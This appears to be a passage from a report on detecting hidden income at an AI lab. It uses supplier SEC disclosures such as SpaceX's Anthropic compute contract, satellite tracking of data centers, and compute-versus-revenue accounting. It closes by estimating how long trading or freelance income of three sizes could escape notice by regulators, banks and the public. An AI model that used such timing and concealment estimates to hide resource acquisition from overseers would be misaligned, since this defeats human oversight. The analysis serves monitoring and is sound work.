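A lab that earns money in private still has to spend it on compute, and its suppliers may have to disclose those payments to their own investors. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares in May 2026 when it agreed to provide Anthropic with computing capacity. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

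That is $15 billion a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill was running at about $22 billion a year in the second quarter, so anyone who read SpaceX's prospectus could see that Anthropic's spending was about to rise sharply, five months before Anthropic's own accounts became public. SEC staff also noticed the contract and asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement itself as a material contract.

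Cape Fear Advisors found 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds that owned a stake in the company. A lab without outside investors would have no filings of that kind, but it would still have suppliers.

Suppliers differ in how much they disclose. Broadcom called the beneficiary of its $29 billion guarantee "a customer" in its filing, although its press release named Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but didn't mention Anthropic in its SEC filings in the first half of the year. Google included its contract in a total for all its cloud customers. Suppliers are most likely to name a customer when the contract is large compared with their business or when they are raising money.

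Data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones with satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates their power use partly from the cooling equipment visible from above. These methods show how much capacity exists but not always who is using it. Outsiders could watch SpaceX's Colossus sites grow, for instance, but they learned from the prospectus that Anthropic would pay for part of them.

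Outsiders can combine the two kinds of evidence to roughly check a lab's income. Suppose they learn that Larch, the invented lab, is renting two gigawatts of compute. At $12–15 billion per gigawatt, that costs $24–30 billion a year. Larch receives $12 billion from customers and spends $2 billion on other things, which leaves $10 billion for compute. If it hasn't raised money, borrowed or used up savings, then $14–20 billion a year is coming from somewhere else. Tax investigators use the same method on people who seem to live beyond their declared income.

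The check works only for very large sums. Rent for five gigawatts, about Anthropic's contracted scale, could be $60 billion to $75 billion. Because that range is $15 billion wide, outsiders would miss an unexplained $5 billion but would notice $50 billion.

### Why the information might go unused

Private trading firms are strong evidence that large incomes can attract little attention. Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities have lawfully made billions of dollars a year without publishing the kind of accounts that listed companies publish. Much of what the public knows about their income comes from documents they prepared for lenders, and a lab that didn't borrow wouldn't need to prepare such documents.

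Regulators can also fail to look closely at data they already have. In April 2024, Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, and two former employees over a secret trading strategy. The court case revealed that the strategy traded Indian options and had made about $1 billion in 2023. India's market regulator had access to the trading records, but it said it started examining Jane Street's trades after press reports about the lawsuit. In July 2025, it accused the firm of manipulating the market and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. Jane Street denied wrongdoing.

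The case suggests that even $1 billion from a single market may not prompt an investigation by itself. US authorities also have a problem with volume, since financial institutions file more than 4 million suspicious activity reports a year. A report about an unusually successful company could easily go unread for a long time.

Anthropic can't quietly return to the position of a private trading firm. Leaving the stock market takes public filings and usually a buyout of the other shareholders, and people would ask why it was leaving.

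### Three sizes of income

The table assumes a publicly traded lab of about Anthropic's size whose new income starts on January 1. The times are estimates of when each group could first see the income, not when anyone would understand it.

| Who could see it | $100 million a year | $5 billion a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC, if the lab trades US stocks | Orders by the next day, name within two weeks | The same | The same |
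| The lab's bank | At once, but with little reason to ask | Probably asks within months | Probably asks within weeks |
| The public, from the lab's accounts | Only as part of a total | By mid-May, probably with an explanation | By mid-May, as a separate business |
| The IRS, from the lab's tax return | After 15–22 months | The same | The same, but large tax payments may come sooner |
| The public, from spending on compute | Never | Probably never | When suppliers report large contracts or new sites appear |

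An income of $100 million a year would be easy to miss. If it came from trading, the SEC would have the lab's name and a record of its orders, but it has those for many ordinary investment firms too. If it came from freelance work, the platform would probably notice first, and might suspect that AI was doing the work. A year of that income would cover only about half a day of the compute Anthropic must pay for over the next 12 months.

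With $5 billion a year, a lab could pay for 26 days. To earn this from the 500 stocks in the earlier example, it would have to trade about $12.5 billion a day, or 2.5% of the trading in each stock. Other traders would probably notice a competitor of that size, even if they didn't know who it was. To earn the same amount from paid work, the lab would have to do the work of about 70,000 people earning $70,000 a year. Investors in a listed lab would learn about either business within five months, but a private lab might keep a trading business of this size out of the news for years, as trading firms have done.

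An income of $50 billion would cover about 70% of Anthropic's compute bill. Earning it by trading the 500 stocks would mean doing about 12% of all trading in them. Earning it through paid work would take the equivalent of more than 700,000 workers, almost as many people as Accenture employs. Even a private lab would find that very hard to hide, because it would have thousands of clients or be one of the world's largest traders.

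But the lab would have some time before the public found out. By mid-May it would have earned about $19 billion, enough to pay for three months of Anthropic's compute. If the SEC lets companies report twice a year and the lab waited until mid-August, it would have earned $31 billion, enough for more than five months. A regulator could shorten that delay by asking about the trading records it already receives, but it would need some other reason to suspect that the profits were for anything except more compute.
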